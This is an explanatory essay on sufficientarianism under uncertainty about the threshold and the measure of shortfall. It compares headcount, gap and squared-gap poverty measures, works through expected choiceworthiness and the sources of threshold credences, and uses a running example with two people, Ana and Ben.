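# Sufficientarianism when the threshold and the measure of shortfall are uncertain

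## Sufficientarianism and the two choices it leaves open

Sufficientarianism is the view, in moral and political philosophy, that what matters in a distribution is that people have enough. Its defenders contrast it with egalitarianism, which holds that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others, and with utilitarianism, which holds that only total well-being matters. The view has practical appeal because poverty relief and guaranteed minimums of schooling or health care look like attempts to give people enough, though many people support those policies for other reasons.

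The modern debate goes back to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued in a 1987 article, "Equality as a Moral Ideal", that economic equality has no moral importance of its own. He thought that what matters morally is that each person has enough, and that if everyone did, it would be "of no moral consequence whether some had more than others". He called this the doctrine of sufficiency. Frankfurt was writing about money, and he held that a person has enough of it if he is content with having no more, or if it would be reasonable for him to be. In *On Inequality* (2015), he softened the second part of the doctrine slightly, saying that if everyone had enough money, inequalities would be "of no special or deliberate concern".

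In her 2007 article "Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough", Paula Casal separated two sufficientarian claims, and most later writers use her labels for them. The positive thesis is that it is especially important to get people to the threshold, the level at which a person has enough. In Casal's wording, quoted by Shields (2012) in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, it stresses "the importance of people living above a certain threshold, free from deprivation". The negative thesis is that inequalities above the threshold do not matter, so once everyone has enough there is no further reason for equality or for priority to the worse off.

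Many people hold the positive thesis without the negative one. Shields replaces the negative thesis with the weaker claim that once people have enough, our reasons for benefiting them further change in character but do not necessarily disappear. Knight (2021), in *Enough is too much*, treats the positive thesis as the core of the view. He says the standard position today is that providing enough, or as close to enough as possible, comes before every other distributive aim, though equality may still count once that is done. Most current defenders make this priority absolute, so that no benefit above the threshold, however large, can outweigh any benefit below it.

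The threshold also has to matter for its own sake. Knight imagines people who need 100 pills to be free of severe pain and for whom any further pills are merely decorative. Utilitarians and egalitarians would care a great deal about the hundredth pill, but only because of what the pills do for people. Timmer (2021) includes this requirement in his definition of sufficientarianism in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*. On his definition, a sufficientarian has non-instrumental reasons to prioritize benefits below some threshold over benefits above it on the same scale.

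### Well-being levels and priority weights

Numbers make it easier to compare the view with its rivals, so let w be a person's level of well-being, on a scale that allows comparisons between people. Frankfurt's scale was money, and some later writers prefer capabilities (what a person is able to do and be), but the structure is much the same. The scale has to support comparisons of differences as well as levels, so that we can say one person gained twice as much as another. This is a substantial assumption, and not every version of sufficientarianism needs all of it. Adding up how much people lack requires comparing differences, but counting the people who have less than enough only requires comparing each person's level with the threshold.

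The priority weight at w is the moral value of one more unit of well-being for a person at level w. A utilitarian scores an outcome by adding up everyone's well-being, so the weight is the same at every level and the graph of moral value against w is a straight line. A prioritarian holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines the view as applying a function g to each person's level of well-being and adding up the results, where g always rises with w, but by less and less. The graph is then a curve whose slope, the priority weight, falls as w rises but never reaches zero.

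Prioritarians can differ on how fast the weight given to a benefit falls as the recipient becomes better off. The philosopher Thomas Nagel described a parent who must choose between moving to the city, where one of his two children can get treatment for a serious condition, and moving to the suburbs, which would suit the healthy child. Derek Parfit, whose 1991 lecture made prioritarianism a standard position, gave the healthy child a wellbeing of 20 and the ill child 10 in the city, and 25 and 9 in the suburbs. A utilitarian would choose the suburbs, where the total is 34 rather than 30. A prioritarian who uses the square root as g would also choose the suburbs, by 8 to about 7.63. One who uses −1/w, which bends more sharply, would narrowly favour the city. Giving "more weight to the worse off" therefore settles relatively few cases until g is specified.

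All prioritarians favor a Pigou–Dalton transfer, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton. This is a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person that doesn't change the total or reverse their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example with four people at 10, 2, 25 and 5. Moving three units from the first person to the second changes the levels to 7, 5, 25 and 5. The total stays at 42, so a utilitarian is indifferent. A prioritarian judges the second distribution better, whatever the shape of her curve, because the three units count for more when they go to the worse-off person.

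A sufficientarian who accepts the negative thesis is indifferent to some of these transfers. If two people both have more than enough, and the richer gives a little to the poorer, nothing has improved by her lights. The same encyclopedia entry reports a result which makes this more than a curiosity. Take any ranking of distributions that is impartial between people and that counts it as an improvement when someone gains and nobody loses. Suppose it also has three further properties:

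- It approves of every Pigou–Dalton transfer.
- It ignores the levels of people whom the choice does not affect.
- It is continuous, meaning that a strict verdict survives sufficiently small changes in everyone's well-being.

A ranking with all three properties is prioritarian. Sufficientarianism, in the version the entry describes (absolute priority below the threshold, simple addition above it), has the second property but lacks the other two because of the threshold. This gives some reason to suspect that uncertainty about the threshold might push the view towards prioritarianism, but whether that happens depends on what the sufficientarian is measuring.

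### Where the threshold lies, and what to count below it

To rank distributions by the principle that people should have enough, we must first specify how much is enough. Frankfurt's answer was contentment, and later writers have appealed to dignity, freedom from duress, or the point at which an impartial spectator would stop feeling compassion. We have no reason to expect all of these standards to give the same threshold, and Casal complained that sufficientarians draw some of their support from being unclear about it. Knight sets the threshold at 100 units for the sake of argument, and points out that sufficientarians would then judge the situations of a person at 99 and a person at 100 very differently, even though the two have nearly the same amount. If the threshold were 98 instead, this large moral difference between them would disappear.

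The other open choice is whether to minimize the number of people who fall short or the total amount by which they fall short. Suppose, on Knight's scale, that one person is at 99 and another at 20, and that we can give either one unit to the first or fifty to the second. Giving the one unit brings the first person up to the threshold. Giving the fifty removes fifty times as much shortfall but leaves the number of people below the threshold unchanged. Economists who measure poverty face the same choice, and the Foster–Greer–Thorbecke indices, a standard family of poverty measures, cover both options.

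Philosophers have defended both views. Shields lists Frankfurt, Dale Dorsey, Edward Page and John Roemer as advocates of the headcount. Roger Crisp and Robert Huseby care about how badly off people below the threshold are, and give the most weight to those furthest down. Knight's phrase "as close to enough as is possible" suggests the same view, though he concedes that its meaning is complicated. Timmer thinks sufficientarians are committed both to lifting people over the threshold and to benefiting those who remain under it, and that they must explain which takes priority when the two conflict.

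### Acting on a divided credence

Someone could be quite sure that sufficientarianism is right and still not know how to answer either question. She might have a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 1/2 that the threshold lies at one level and 1/4 that it lies somewhat higher. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) develop a general account of how to act in such a position. They usually speak of credence in complete moral theories, but they also allow credence in partial theories or single moral considerations, such as a claim about where the threshold lies.

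Their default rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a given moral view is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. To calculate its expected choiceworthiness, we multiply its choiceworthiness on each view by our credence in that view and add the results.

MacAskill and his co-authors describe Jane, who can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto and who thinks it likely, but not certain, that animal welfare has no moral value. In their version she would enjoy the two dishes equally, so the risotto is the obvious choice. In a variant with invented numbers, she would enjoy the foie gras slightly more. The risotto scores 0 whether or not animal welfare matters. The foie gras scores 1, for the extra pleasure, if animal welfare does not matter, and −10 if it does. If Jane's credences in these two views are 0.8 and 0.2, the expected choiceworthiness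 of the foie gras is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2. She should therefore order the risotto, even though she thinks it four times as likely as not that the foie gras is the better choice, because more is at stake if animal welfare matters. The same holds as long as her credence that animal welfare matters is above 1/11.

Many philosophers reject this rule. Some deny that moral uncertainty affects what a person ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls their position externalism and names Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden among its defenders. For an externalist, what Jane ought to order depends on whether animal welfare matters, not on what she believes about it. Likewise, if enough is in fact 10 units, a person ought to distribute things accordingly, however unsure she is of the number. This position is coherent,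 but it doesn't much help someone who has to decide now and cannot find out where the threshold is.

Another rival, called "My Favourite Theory", is to act on the view one finds most likely and ignore the rest. It seems particularly ill-suited to thresholds. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with a credence of 2% in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism that differ slightly in their curves. By this rule she should act as a utilitarian, although she is 98% sure that utilitarianism is false. A sufficientarian who spreads her credence over a hundred candidate thresholds is in much the same situation, and would act on a threshold she barely believes in.

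The most serious difficulty is that averaging over moral views requires comparing the stakes on one view with the stakes on another, and it is not obvious that there is any fact about how they compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one strategy for a limited range of cases, which is to find something that both views value and assume that it has the same value on each. This seems well suited to two views that both add up shortfalls and disagree only about the threshold, since a unit of shortfall can serve as the common measure. A view that counts the people below the threshold and a view that adds up their shortfalls have no such shared unit.

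### Ana and Ben

An example with two people and three possible thresholds shows both kinds of uncertainty. Ana's well-being level is 7 and Ben's is 9. Two more units are available, and both must go to the same person. If Ana gets them, she and Ben both end up at 9. If Ben gets them, Ana stays at 7 and he rises to 11.

The total is 18 either way, so a utilitarian has no preference. A prioritarian gives the units to Ana. Unlike in Nagel's case, this doesn't depend on how much priority the prioritarian gives to the worse off, because a Pigou–Dalton transfer of two units from Ben to Ana turns the outcome with Ana at 7 and Ben at 11 into the one with both at 9.

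Suppose first that the sufficientarian is certain the threshold is 10. Then suppose instead that she is unsure, with credence 1/4 that it is 8, 1/2 that it is 10, and 1/4 that it is 12. The credence-weighted average is still 10, so if her verdict differs between the two cases, the difference must be due to the spread of possible thresholds. Ben has enough if the threshold is 8 but falls short if it is 10 or 12, while Ana falls short at all three thresholds.

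## Headcount, gap and squared gap

A sufficientarian who is certain that the threshold is 10 must still choose a measure of shortfall before she can say whether Ana or Ben should get the two units. Economists have a standard family of poverty measures, called FGT after James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke, who published it in 1984. The World Bank and many UN agencies report these measures regularly. The three economists wrote the formula for incomes and a poverty line, but it works equally well for levels of well-being and a threshold T.

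### The formula

For a population of n people, the measure is

Pα = (1/n) × Σ [(T − wᵢ)/T]^α, where the sum runs over everyone with wᵢ < T.

Here wᵢ is the well-being of person i, so T − wᵢ is how far she falls short of the threshold. Dividing this by T gives her normalised gap, the share of the threshold that she lacks. We then raise the normalised gap to the power α and add up the results for everyone below the threshold. People at or above it add nothing to the sum but still count towards n, so Pα is an average over the whole population.

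If α is 0, everyone below the threshold contributes 1, and P₀ is the headcount as a share of the population. If α is 1, each person contributes her normalised gap. If α is 2, she contributes its square, which weights each gap by its own size. Foster, Greer and Thorbecke (2010), in *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures*, interpret α as a degree of "poverty aversion". A person whose gap is twice someone else's counts 2^α times as much. If the threshold is 10 and Ana lacks 3 units while Ben lacks 1, Ana's shortfall counts the same as Ben's when α is 0, three times as much when α is 1 and nine times as much when α is 2. As α grows without limit, only the condition of the worst off matters.

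Dividing by T and by n does not change how we rank distributions as long as both stay fixed, so we can then leave the gaps in units of well-being and work with whole numbers. When the population changes, the choice between an average and a total can change the ranking. Foster and colleagues point out that between 1981 and 2005 the share of people in sub-Saharan Africa living on less than $1.25 a day fell from 53.4% to 50.9%, while their number rose from 212 million to 388 million. Whether poverty fell depends on which we care about. Dividing by T also matters when we compare shortfalls from different thresholds.

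### Sen's axioms and the Kenyan survey

In the early 1970s, economists who discussed poverty measurement mostly argued about where to draw the poverty line. Amartya Sen (1976), in *Poverty*, pointed out that this leaves a second problem, which is how to combine information about the people below the line into a single index. He proposed two conditions that an index should meet:

- Monotonicity: other things equal, if a person below the line loses income, measured poverty must rise.
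- The transfer axiom: other things equal, if a person below the line transfers income to anyone richer, measured poverty must rise.

Sen observed that the two indices in common use at the time, the headcount and the total income gap, both violate the transfer axiom. The headcount also violates monotonicity, but the total income gap, which the US Social Security Administration used, satisfies it.

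Sen's own index weights each person's gap by her rank among the poor. If there are q poor people, the poorest has weight q, the next poorest q − 1, and so on down to 1. The index satisfies monotonicity, and it satisfies the transfer axiom as long as the transfer does not lift the recipient over the threshold. When it does, the index can fall, because there is one fewer poor person. The weights don't depend on how far apart people are. If Ana and Ben were the only two people below the threshold, Ana's gap would get twice the weight of Ben's whether she was at 1 or at 8. Her weight would also go up if a third person, better off than she is, fell below the threshold.

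Thorbecke had doubts about these rank weights and a practical reason to look for something else. He had advised the Kenyan government on its 1979–1983 development plan, which aimed largely at reducing malnutrition and food poverty, but the government knew very little about how many households were poor or where they lived. A 1975 survey of rural households contained good data that nobody had analysed systematically. The International Labour Office invited Thorbecke to analyse it, and he brought in his student Greer. Thorbecke discussed an alternative to rank weights with Sen when Sen visited Cornell University in October 1979, and Greer then drafted a thesis proposal around the idea of weighting each shortfall by its own size. Foster, a theorist working on inequality measures, joined them, and the three presented the result in *A Class of Decomposable Poverty Measures* (1984).

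A poverty measure is decomposable if national poverty is the average of poverty in each region, weighted by population. A government needs this property if it wants to know which regions contribute most to poverty. All the FGT measures have it, including the headcount, but Sen's index does not. Prioritarian rankings have a closely related property. How they rank the options in a choice does not depend on how well off the unaffected people are.

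### Testing the three measures

To check the three main measures against Sen's conditions, suppose Ana is at 7, Ben is at 9 and the threshold is 10. The headcount is 2, the total gap is 3 + 1 = 4 and the total squared gap is 9 + 1 = 10.

Suppose Ana loses a unit and falls to 6. Monotonicity requires measured poverty to rise. The headcount stays at 2, so it does not meet this requirement. The gap rises to 5 and the squared gap to 17.

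Suppose Ana gives a unit to Ben, leaving her at 6 and him at 10. The transfer axiom requires poverty to rise, because a poorer person has given something to a richer one. The headcount falls to 1, since Ben now has enough. The gap stays at 4, because Ben gains what Ana loses. Only the squared gap rises, from 10 to 16.

The squared gap passes this test in general. If a person with gap a gives t units to someone with a smaller gap b, and neither ends up above the threshold, the total changes by

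(a + t)² + (b − t)² − a² − b² = 2t(a − b) + 2t²,

which is always positive. If the recipient ends up above the threshold, or was there already, some or all of the transfer goes to a person for whom it removes no shortfall, so the total rises by even more than the shortfall it removes could offset.

The headcount violates the transfer axiom more seriously than the gap does. When a poorer person gives to a richer one, the headcount can fall, but the gap never does. The gap stays the same if both people remain below the threshold. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, distinguishes weak versions of both conditions, which apply only when the number of poor people stays the same and do not require the measure to change. The headcount meets these weak versions, and by Sen's standard it moves in the wrong direction only when someone crosses the threshold.

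Foster and colleagues show that monotonicity holds for every α above 0, and the transfer axiom for every α above 1. A further condition, transfer sensitivity, holds only for α above 2. It requires, roughly, that a transfer from a poorer to a richer person count as worse when it happens further down the scale. The squared gap, where α is exactly 2, does not meet this condition because the increase in the formula above depends on the difference between a and b but not on their size. A transfer of one unit from a person at 1 to a person at 3 adds 6 to the squared gap, and so does the same transfer from a person at 6 to a person at 8. Someone who thinks the first transfer is worse needs an α above 2.

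### Ana and Ben with a known threshold

Giving the two available units to Ana leaves both people at 9, while giving them to Ben leaves Ana at 7 and Ben at 11. With the threshold at 10, the three measures are as follows.

| Measure | Before | If Ana gets the units | If Ben gets the units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 2 | 2 (falls by 0) | 1 (falls by 1) |
| Absolute gap | 4 | 2 (falls by 2) | 3 (falls by 1) |
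| Absolute squared gap | 10 | 2 (falls by 8) | 9 (falls by 1) |

A sufficientarian who counts heads gives the two units to Ben, while one who adds up gaps or squared gaps gives them to Ana. The one who adds up gaps chooses Ana only because Ben needs just one unit to reach the threshold of 10, and the second would take him past it to 11. If there were only one unit to give, it would reduce the total gap by one whoever got it, so this sufficientarian would be indifferent. One who adds up squared gaps would still choose Ana, because she is further below the threshold, and giving her the unit would reduce the total by 5, compared with 1 for Ben.

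Values of α between 0 and 1 are also possible, and the verdict changes within this range. Helping Ana lowers the total by 3^α − 1, since her gap falls from 3 to 1, and helping Ben lowers it by 1. These reductions are equal when 3^α = 2, which is at α ≈ 0.63. Values of α between 0.63 and 1 therefore favour helping Ana but still violate the transfer axiom. For any α between 0 and 1, a unit of benefit counts more the closer a person is to the threshold, which is the opposite of giving priority to the worse off.

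### The upward transfers objection

The best-known argument against counting heads is the excessive upward transfers objection. Shields states it with a threshold of 100 units, where someone at 100 is very well off and someone at 1 is extremely badly off. We can either raise one person from 99 to 100 or raise another from 1 to 99. As in Knight's case of people at 99 and 20, only helping the better-off person brings anyone up to the threshold, so a sufficientarian who only counts heads must do that. Shields thinks we should help the very badly off person instead, and it is hard to disagree. Helping the better-off person reduces both the gap and the squared gap by 1, while helping the worse-off person reduces the gap by 98 and the squared gap by 9,800.

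Nobody loses anything in this case, but the headcount has harsher implications when people do. It does not rise when someone already below the threshold becomes worse off. If we could raise one person from 99 to 100 only by taking 49 units from each of a thousand people at 50, the headcount would fall by one, so the result would be an improvement by that measure.

Timmer (2021), in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, accepts that the verdict in Shields's case seems unjust, but allows that things may be different if the threshold is very low. If the threshold is the level needed to stay alive, for example, it is much more plausible that reaching it matters more than any improvement that falls short of it.

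### The case for counting heads

Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022), in *Generalized Poverty-gap Orderings*, say that advocates of the headcount as the only indicator of poverty are difficult to find. Such advocates are somewhat easier to find among the philosophers already named. Frankfurt wanted to distribute resources so as "to maximize the incidence of sufficiency". Dorsey (2008), in *Toward a theory of the basic minimum*, starts from the idea that a just society guarantees everyone a basic minimum, and he holds that it is better for more people to have it, whatever the distribution above and below it. This has some plausibility, because if the state owes each person a minimum, we might ask only whether each person has received it. But a debtor who has paid 99 of the 100 he owes has surely done better than one who has paid 1, so treating the minimum as a debt does not obviously support the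 headcount.

The headcount is most persuasive when a partial gain is worth little or nothing. In Timmer's example, everyone in a group will die of a grave injury unless they have an operation, and it seems right to perform as many life-saving operations as possible. Similarly, suppose that six patients each need three doses of a drug to survive, and that we have twelve doses. If we give everyone two doses, all six die, whereas four survive if we give them three each. The headcount rightly favours saving the four. The total gap is 6 doses either way, so someone who adds up gaps is indifferent. The squared gap is 6 if everyone gets two doses and 18 if four people get three, so someone who minimises it would let all six patients die.

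This is a serious problem for anyone who measures shortfall in doses, but much less of one for someone who measures it in well-being. Suppose the patients have a well-being level of 2 without a full course of the drug and 10 with it, and the threshold is 10. Giving two doses to each of the six patients leaves them all with a gap of 8, for a total of 48, while saving four leaves two patients with that gap, for a total of 16. The squared gaps total 384 and 128. Saving the four is now better on all three measures, because a partial course of the drug produces no partial gain in well-being. Cases like this are therefore good evidence that we should be careful about what we measure shortfall in, but rather weak evidence for using the headcount once we measure it in well-being.

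Philosophers discuss such examples as lifeboat cases, in which we can save some members of a group but not all. Hun Chung has argued that sufficientarians give implausible answers in these cases. Davies (2022) replies in *The prospects for 'prospect utilitarianism'* that this criticism is misplaced. Cato and Chung (2023) return to the dispute in *Why Not Prospect Utilitarianism Instead of Sufficientarianism?*, which formally compares prospect utilitarianism with sufficientarianism.

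Timmer has a different defence, which does not depend on partial gains being worthless. He argues that Shields's objection has the wrong target, because a person can hold that it is in one respect better for more people to have enough without holding that this outweighs everything else. She can say that there is a reason to bring the person at 99 up to the threshold and a much stronger reason to help the person at 1. Timmer thinks that sufficientarians are committed to the first kind of reason. If having enough is valuable in itself, not just for its effects, there must be something good about a person's coming to have enough.

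I think many sufficientarians would reject the last step.

They could say that how much a person lacks matters in itself, and comes in degrees, while reaching the point where she lacks nothing has no extra value. On that view, the only reason to give the person at 99 one more unit is that it removes a unit of shortfall. Timmer's argument shows that the headcount can be part of a sufficientarian view, but it does not support the position of Frankfurt and Dorsey, who judge outcomes only by the number of people with enough.

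Foster and colleagues mention a mixed measure of this kind that the economists Gary Fields and François Bourguignon proposed, δP₀ + Pα, where δ is above 0 and α is above 1. Each person below the threshold adds a fixed amount and a further amount that grows with the depth of her shortfall. The formula doesn't determine δ, which sets the weight of the headcount relative to Pα, so someone has to choose it.

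The headcount is far more common than any of its rivals. *Simple Distribution Sensitive Welfare Measures* (Kraay, Lakner and colleagues, 2025) reports a March 2023 search for the names of the main poverty measures. In EconLit, a database of economic research, 40,832 documents mentioned the poverty rate or poverty headcount and 473 mentioned the squared poverty gap, a ratio of about 86 to 1. In documents from multilateral development banks, the counts were 26,730 and 681, or about 39 to 1. The paper describes the difference as two to three orders of magnitude, which overstates it for these two collections. The search also counts passing uses of the phrase "poverty rate", so it is a better measure of the headcount's familiarity than of how many economists would defend it. Kraay and colleagues attribute the headcount's popularity largely to its simplicity, and they quote Harold Watts's 1969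 remark that it has "little but its simplicity to recommend it".

### Priority that rises with depth

Crisp's version of sufficientarianism avoids the upward transfers objection by giving more weight to people the further they are below the threshold. We can write the part of his view that concerns shortfalls by giving each person the value

min{g(w), g(T)},

and adding up these values. As in prioritarianism, g is a function that rises with w, but by less and less. A person below the threshold contributes g(w), and a person at or above it contributes g(T) however well off she is. Below the threshold, then, the view works exactly like prioritarianism, and above it extra well-being adds nothing to the sum.

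Bossert and colleagues arrive at the same structure from poverty measurement. Their generalised poverty-gap orderings rank distributions by the sum of g(T) − g(w) over everyone below the threshold, with a smaller sum being better. The expression g(T) − min{g(w), g(T)} equals g(T) − g(w) for anyone below the threshold and zero for everyone else. So in a population of n people, the poverty-gap sum equals n × g(T) minus the sum of the values in Crisp's formula. When n and T are fixed, minimising one sum is the same as maximising the other. If g(w) = w, the poverty-gap sum is the ordinary gap.

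They show that these are the only rankings that satisfy six conditions. Two are familiar: a loss to someone below the threshold always makes things worse, and people whom a choice leaves unaffected do not influence the verdict. A third is impartiality between people. The other three are more particular:

- Neither the levels nor the existence of people with enough makes any difference.
- Small changes in the levels of people at or below the threshold never produce a sudden change in the ranking.
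- If everyone in two distributions is below the threshold, raising the threshold does not change which distribution is better.

If we add the transfer axiom for people below the threshold, g must be strictly concave, so each further unit counts for less. If we also require that multiplying every level and the threshold by the same number does not change the ranking, g must be either the logarithm of w or w raised to a power between 0 and 1.

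Bossert and colleagues differ from Timmer in accepting the condition about small changes. It rules out any bonus for crossing the threshold, because such a bonus would appear all at once as a person moved from just below T to T. They see nothing wrong with leaving the bonus out. On their view, an extra person below the threshold still makes things worse, but only by the amount she falls short. Whether this is adequate depends on whether having enough is good over and above not lacking anything, as Timmer believes, and mathematics cannot settle that.

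At a threshold of 10, every version of Crisp's formula gives the two units to Ana. She moves from 7 to 9, while Ben's gain counts only from 9 to 10. Because g is concave, two units lower down must count for more than one unit higher up. With the logarithm, Ana's gain counts for about 0.25 and Ben's for about 0.11.

The priority weight is the slope of this function. With the logarithm, it is 1/w below the threshold, so it falls gradually to 1/10 just below T and then drops to zero. For the ordinary gap, it is 1 below T and zero above it. For the squared gap, it is 2(T − w) below T, which declines linearly to zero at T with no sudden drop. The headcount is flat on both sides of T, so a small gain has no value unless it takes someone across the threshold.

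For any one threshold, we can fit the squared gap into Crisp's formula by setting g(w) = −(T − w)². But this g changes when T does, so the squared gap violates the condition about raising the threshold. For example, suppose two people could both be at 5, or one could be at 3 and the other at 8. If the threshold is 10, the squared gaps add up to 25 + 25 = 50 in the equal distribution and 49 + 4 = 53 in the unequal one, so the equal distribution is better. If the threshold is 12, they add up to 49 + 49 = 98 and 81 + 16 = 97, so the unequal distribution is better, although both people are below the threshold in every case. With the logarithm, the equal distribution is better at either threshold, so we need to know which threshold is correct only if we use the squared gap.

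## Why the threshold is uncertain, and where credences could come from

If the threshold were 8 rather than 10, a sufficientarian who counts how many people have enough would give the two units to Ana instead of Ben, because Ben would already have enough and the units would take Ana past the threshold. The sufficientarian therefore needs some view about where the threshold lies, but Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, call the literature "almost silent" on how to determine it. Philosophers have instead mostly offered accounts of what having enough consists in, and these put the threshold at very different levels.

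### Rival accounts of enough

Basic-needs accounts set the lowest thresholds. On these accounts, a person has enough once she has the food, shelter and health care she needs to subsist, so many people whose lives go rather badly would count as having enough. Accounts that appeal to basic capabilities draw on Sen and Martha Nussbaum, and how much they demand depends on which capabilities count as basic. For example, being able to take part in the life of one's society requires considerably more than being able to feed oneself.

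Crisp puts the threshold at the level where an impartial spectator would stop feeling compassion. This test does not fix a specific level. If the spectator feels compassion only for people who are hungry or ill, the threshold is close to subsistence, but if she also feels it for people who are lonely or bored by their work, it is much higher. Huseby (2010) bases the threshold on contentment, but contentment depends on expectations. Someone who expects little may be content at a level where most people would be miserable, so either the threshold differs from person to person or we have to ask what would content someone with reasonable expectations. Lasse Nielsen sets the threshold higher still. As Basili and colleagues describe his view, a person at the threshold has no remaining claim of justice to anything more, which makes the negative thesis trivially true.

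Some of this disagreement arises because people want a threshold for different reasons. Benbaji (2006), in *Sufficiency or Priority?*, distinguishes several answers to the question "why sufficiency?". The simplest is that differences between people who are all very well off don't matter morally. Someone convinced by that answer will look for a high threshold, whereas someone who cares mainly about the urgency of hunger will look for one near subsistence.

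### The arbitrariness objection

*Sufficientarianism and incommensurability* (Cato 2024) quotes a passage in which Casal finds it surprising that sufficientarians make so much depend on a threshold they cannot confidently place, though not that they have trouble defining it. She and the philosopher Richard Arneson argue that no location is defensible, because sufficientarians want benefits below the threshold to come first and inequalities above it not to matter. If we put the threshold near subsistence, the priority is plausible, but we have to say that the difference between a billionaire and someone who can barely pay the rent is of no concern. If we put it so high that inequalities above it seem unimportant, the people just below it are already doing well, and it is hard to see why small benefits to them should outrank everything else.

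Huseby replied in a 2020 article that the positive thesis can apply to a lower threshold and the negative thesis to an upper one. This seems to me a good answer to the complaint that no single level suits both theses, but it does not show exactly where either threshold lies. A person slightly below the lower threshold still has a much stronger claim than a person slightly above it, and we can still ask why the threshold is there and not slightly higher.

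The reply also affects what a person's credences should be about. Suppose she feels torn between subsistence and contentment. If she thinks there is one threshold but cannot tell which of the two it is, she might have a credence of 1/2 in each. But if she thinks that benefits are most urgent below subsistence and that inequality stops mattering at contentment, she accepts both thresholds for different purposes, so they are not rival answers. In the FGT measures, T serves both purposes, since only shortfalls below it count. A credence about T must therefore be about where a threshold that serves both lies.

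### Ignorance, vagueness and choice

There may be a correct threshold that we do not know. For example, an impartial spectator's compassion might end at a particular level, and we might be unsure which because none of us is impartial. Credences fit this case well because the claim that the threshold is 8 is either true or false, like the claim that it rained in Lima yesterday.

Cato thinks that "enough" is vague. If a person has enough, she still has enough after a gain, and if she has too little, she still has too little after a loss. So there is a level above which everyone has enough and a level below which nobody does, but for someone in between it may be neither true nor false that she has enough. On this view, it would be a mistake to have a credence of 1/4 that the threshold is exactly 8, because there is no exact threshold. We could still give each level in between a number from 0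 to 1 for how close it comes to being clearly enough, and use these numbers as weights in an average. But the case for maximising expected choiceworthiness concerns people who do not know which moral view is right, and someone who thinks there is no fact to discover is not uncertain in that way. Cato does not average. He ranks one distribution above another only when it is better under every threshold in between.

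Timothy Williamson has argued, against this view of vagueness, that vague words have sharp boundaries we cannot discover. If he is right, vagueness about "enough" is a kind of ignorance, and credences can represent it. Cato also supports his interval by noting that there are many plausible ways to set a threshold and that well-informed people disagree about it. These look more like reasons to be uncertain about the threshold than reasons to think "enough" is vague, since people can disagree about a question that has an exact answer.

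The threshold might instead be something for a society to choose. Timmer has proposed choosing it through fair democratic procedures, an approach he calls political sufficientarianism. If the procedure makes a level the threshold, there is no threshold to be ignorant of beforehand. A citizen can have a credence of 1/4 that the vote will settle on 8, but that is a forecast about other citizens. She still needs some basis for her own vote, and if she asks what would really be enough, she can have credences about the answer.

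### Argument, surveys and poverty lines

Someone who thinks the question has an answer could start from the arguments for the rival accounts. Suppose she has a credence of 1/2 in the basic needs account and 1/2 in the contentment account, and is unsure which threshold each implies. She thinks 8 and 10 are equally likely if the basic needs account is right, and 10 and 12 are equally likely if the contentment account is right. Her credence in 8 is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and so is her credence in 12. Her credence in 10 is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, because 10 is possible on both accounts. These are the credences in the example of Ana and Ben. The hard part is translating accounts stated in terms of calories, capabilities and feelings into levels on one scale.

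She could also ask people. Economists have long asked households in surveys what minimum income they would need to make ends meet, and Xun and Lubrano, in *A Bayesian Measure of Poverty in the Developing World*, explain how to turn the answers into a poverty line. Richer households usually give higher figures, so economists estimate how the answers rise with income and set the line at the income where the answer equals the household's own income. If a typical household with income y says that it needs 60 + 0.4y, the line is 60/(1 − 0.4) = 100. A household with 50 says it needs 80, one with 200 says 140, and one with 100 says 100. The answers in this example differ only because incomes differ, so their spread doesn't show how uncertain anyone is.

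Official poverty lines are a third possible source. According to the World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), the international line is now $3.00 per person per day, up from $2.15, in dollars adjusted for price differences between countries (purchasing power parity). The World Bank's *Measuring Poverty* describes this as the line for extreme poverty in low-income economies and puts around one person in ten worldwide below it. The Bank also has higher lines, which stood at $3.65 and $6.85 before the revision, and Business Recorder's *Pakistan's threshold* gives $4.20 as the new line for Pakistan. The Bank had set the earlier lines with the help of 1,381 national poverty lines from 157 countries. The revision used new price data as well as new national lines, so the increase of about 40% in the lowest line does not mean that the Bank's economists now think people need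 40% more to live on.

Xun and Lubrano attach a probability distribution to a poverty line, using data on 74 developing countries that Martin Ravallion and colleagues published in 2009. Ravallion's team averaged the national poverty lines of the 15 countries with the lowest consumption and got $1.25 a day at 2005 purchasing power parities, although the individual lines ran from roughly $0.60 to $2.00. Xun and Lubrano instead fit one equation to the lines of poorer countries and another to those of richer ones, and treat the consumption level that separates the two groups as unknown. They draw a value for that level from the range the data support, sort the countries accordingly, and calculate a common line for the poorer group from its consumption and unemployment. Repeating this many times gives the distribution.

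They estimate the line at $1.48 a day when every country has the same weight, with a 90% probability that it is between $1.30 and $1.65. Weighting countries by population raises the estimate to $1.65, with an interval from $1.50 to $1.79, and weighting them by their number of poor people gives $1.63, with an interval from $1.49 to $1.78. These intervals omit much of the uncertainty because they are calculated on the assumption that the method is right. A population-weighted average of the national lines in the poorer group is $1.01, below all three intervals.

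These distributions show how precisely we can estimate a common line from the lines of poor countries. They should not be treated as moral credences, because someone could know that figure to the cent without having any idea whether it is enough. The national lines also reflect different ideas of what a poverty line is for. Xun and Lubrano retell a story from the economist Anthony Atkinson about English workers who went on strike over a plan to replace tea with milk in the basket of goods behind the official poverty line. Tea had social value despite having no nutritional value. A line that includes tea may differ from one that covers only calories because the two serve different purposes.

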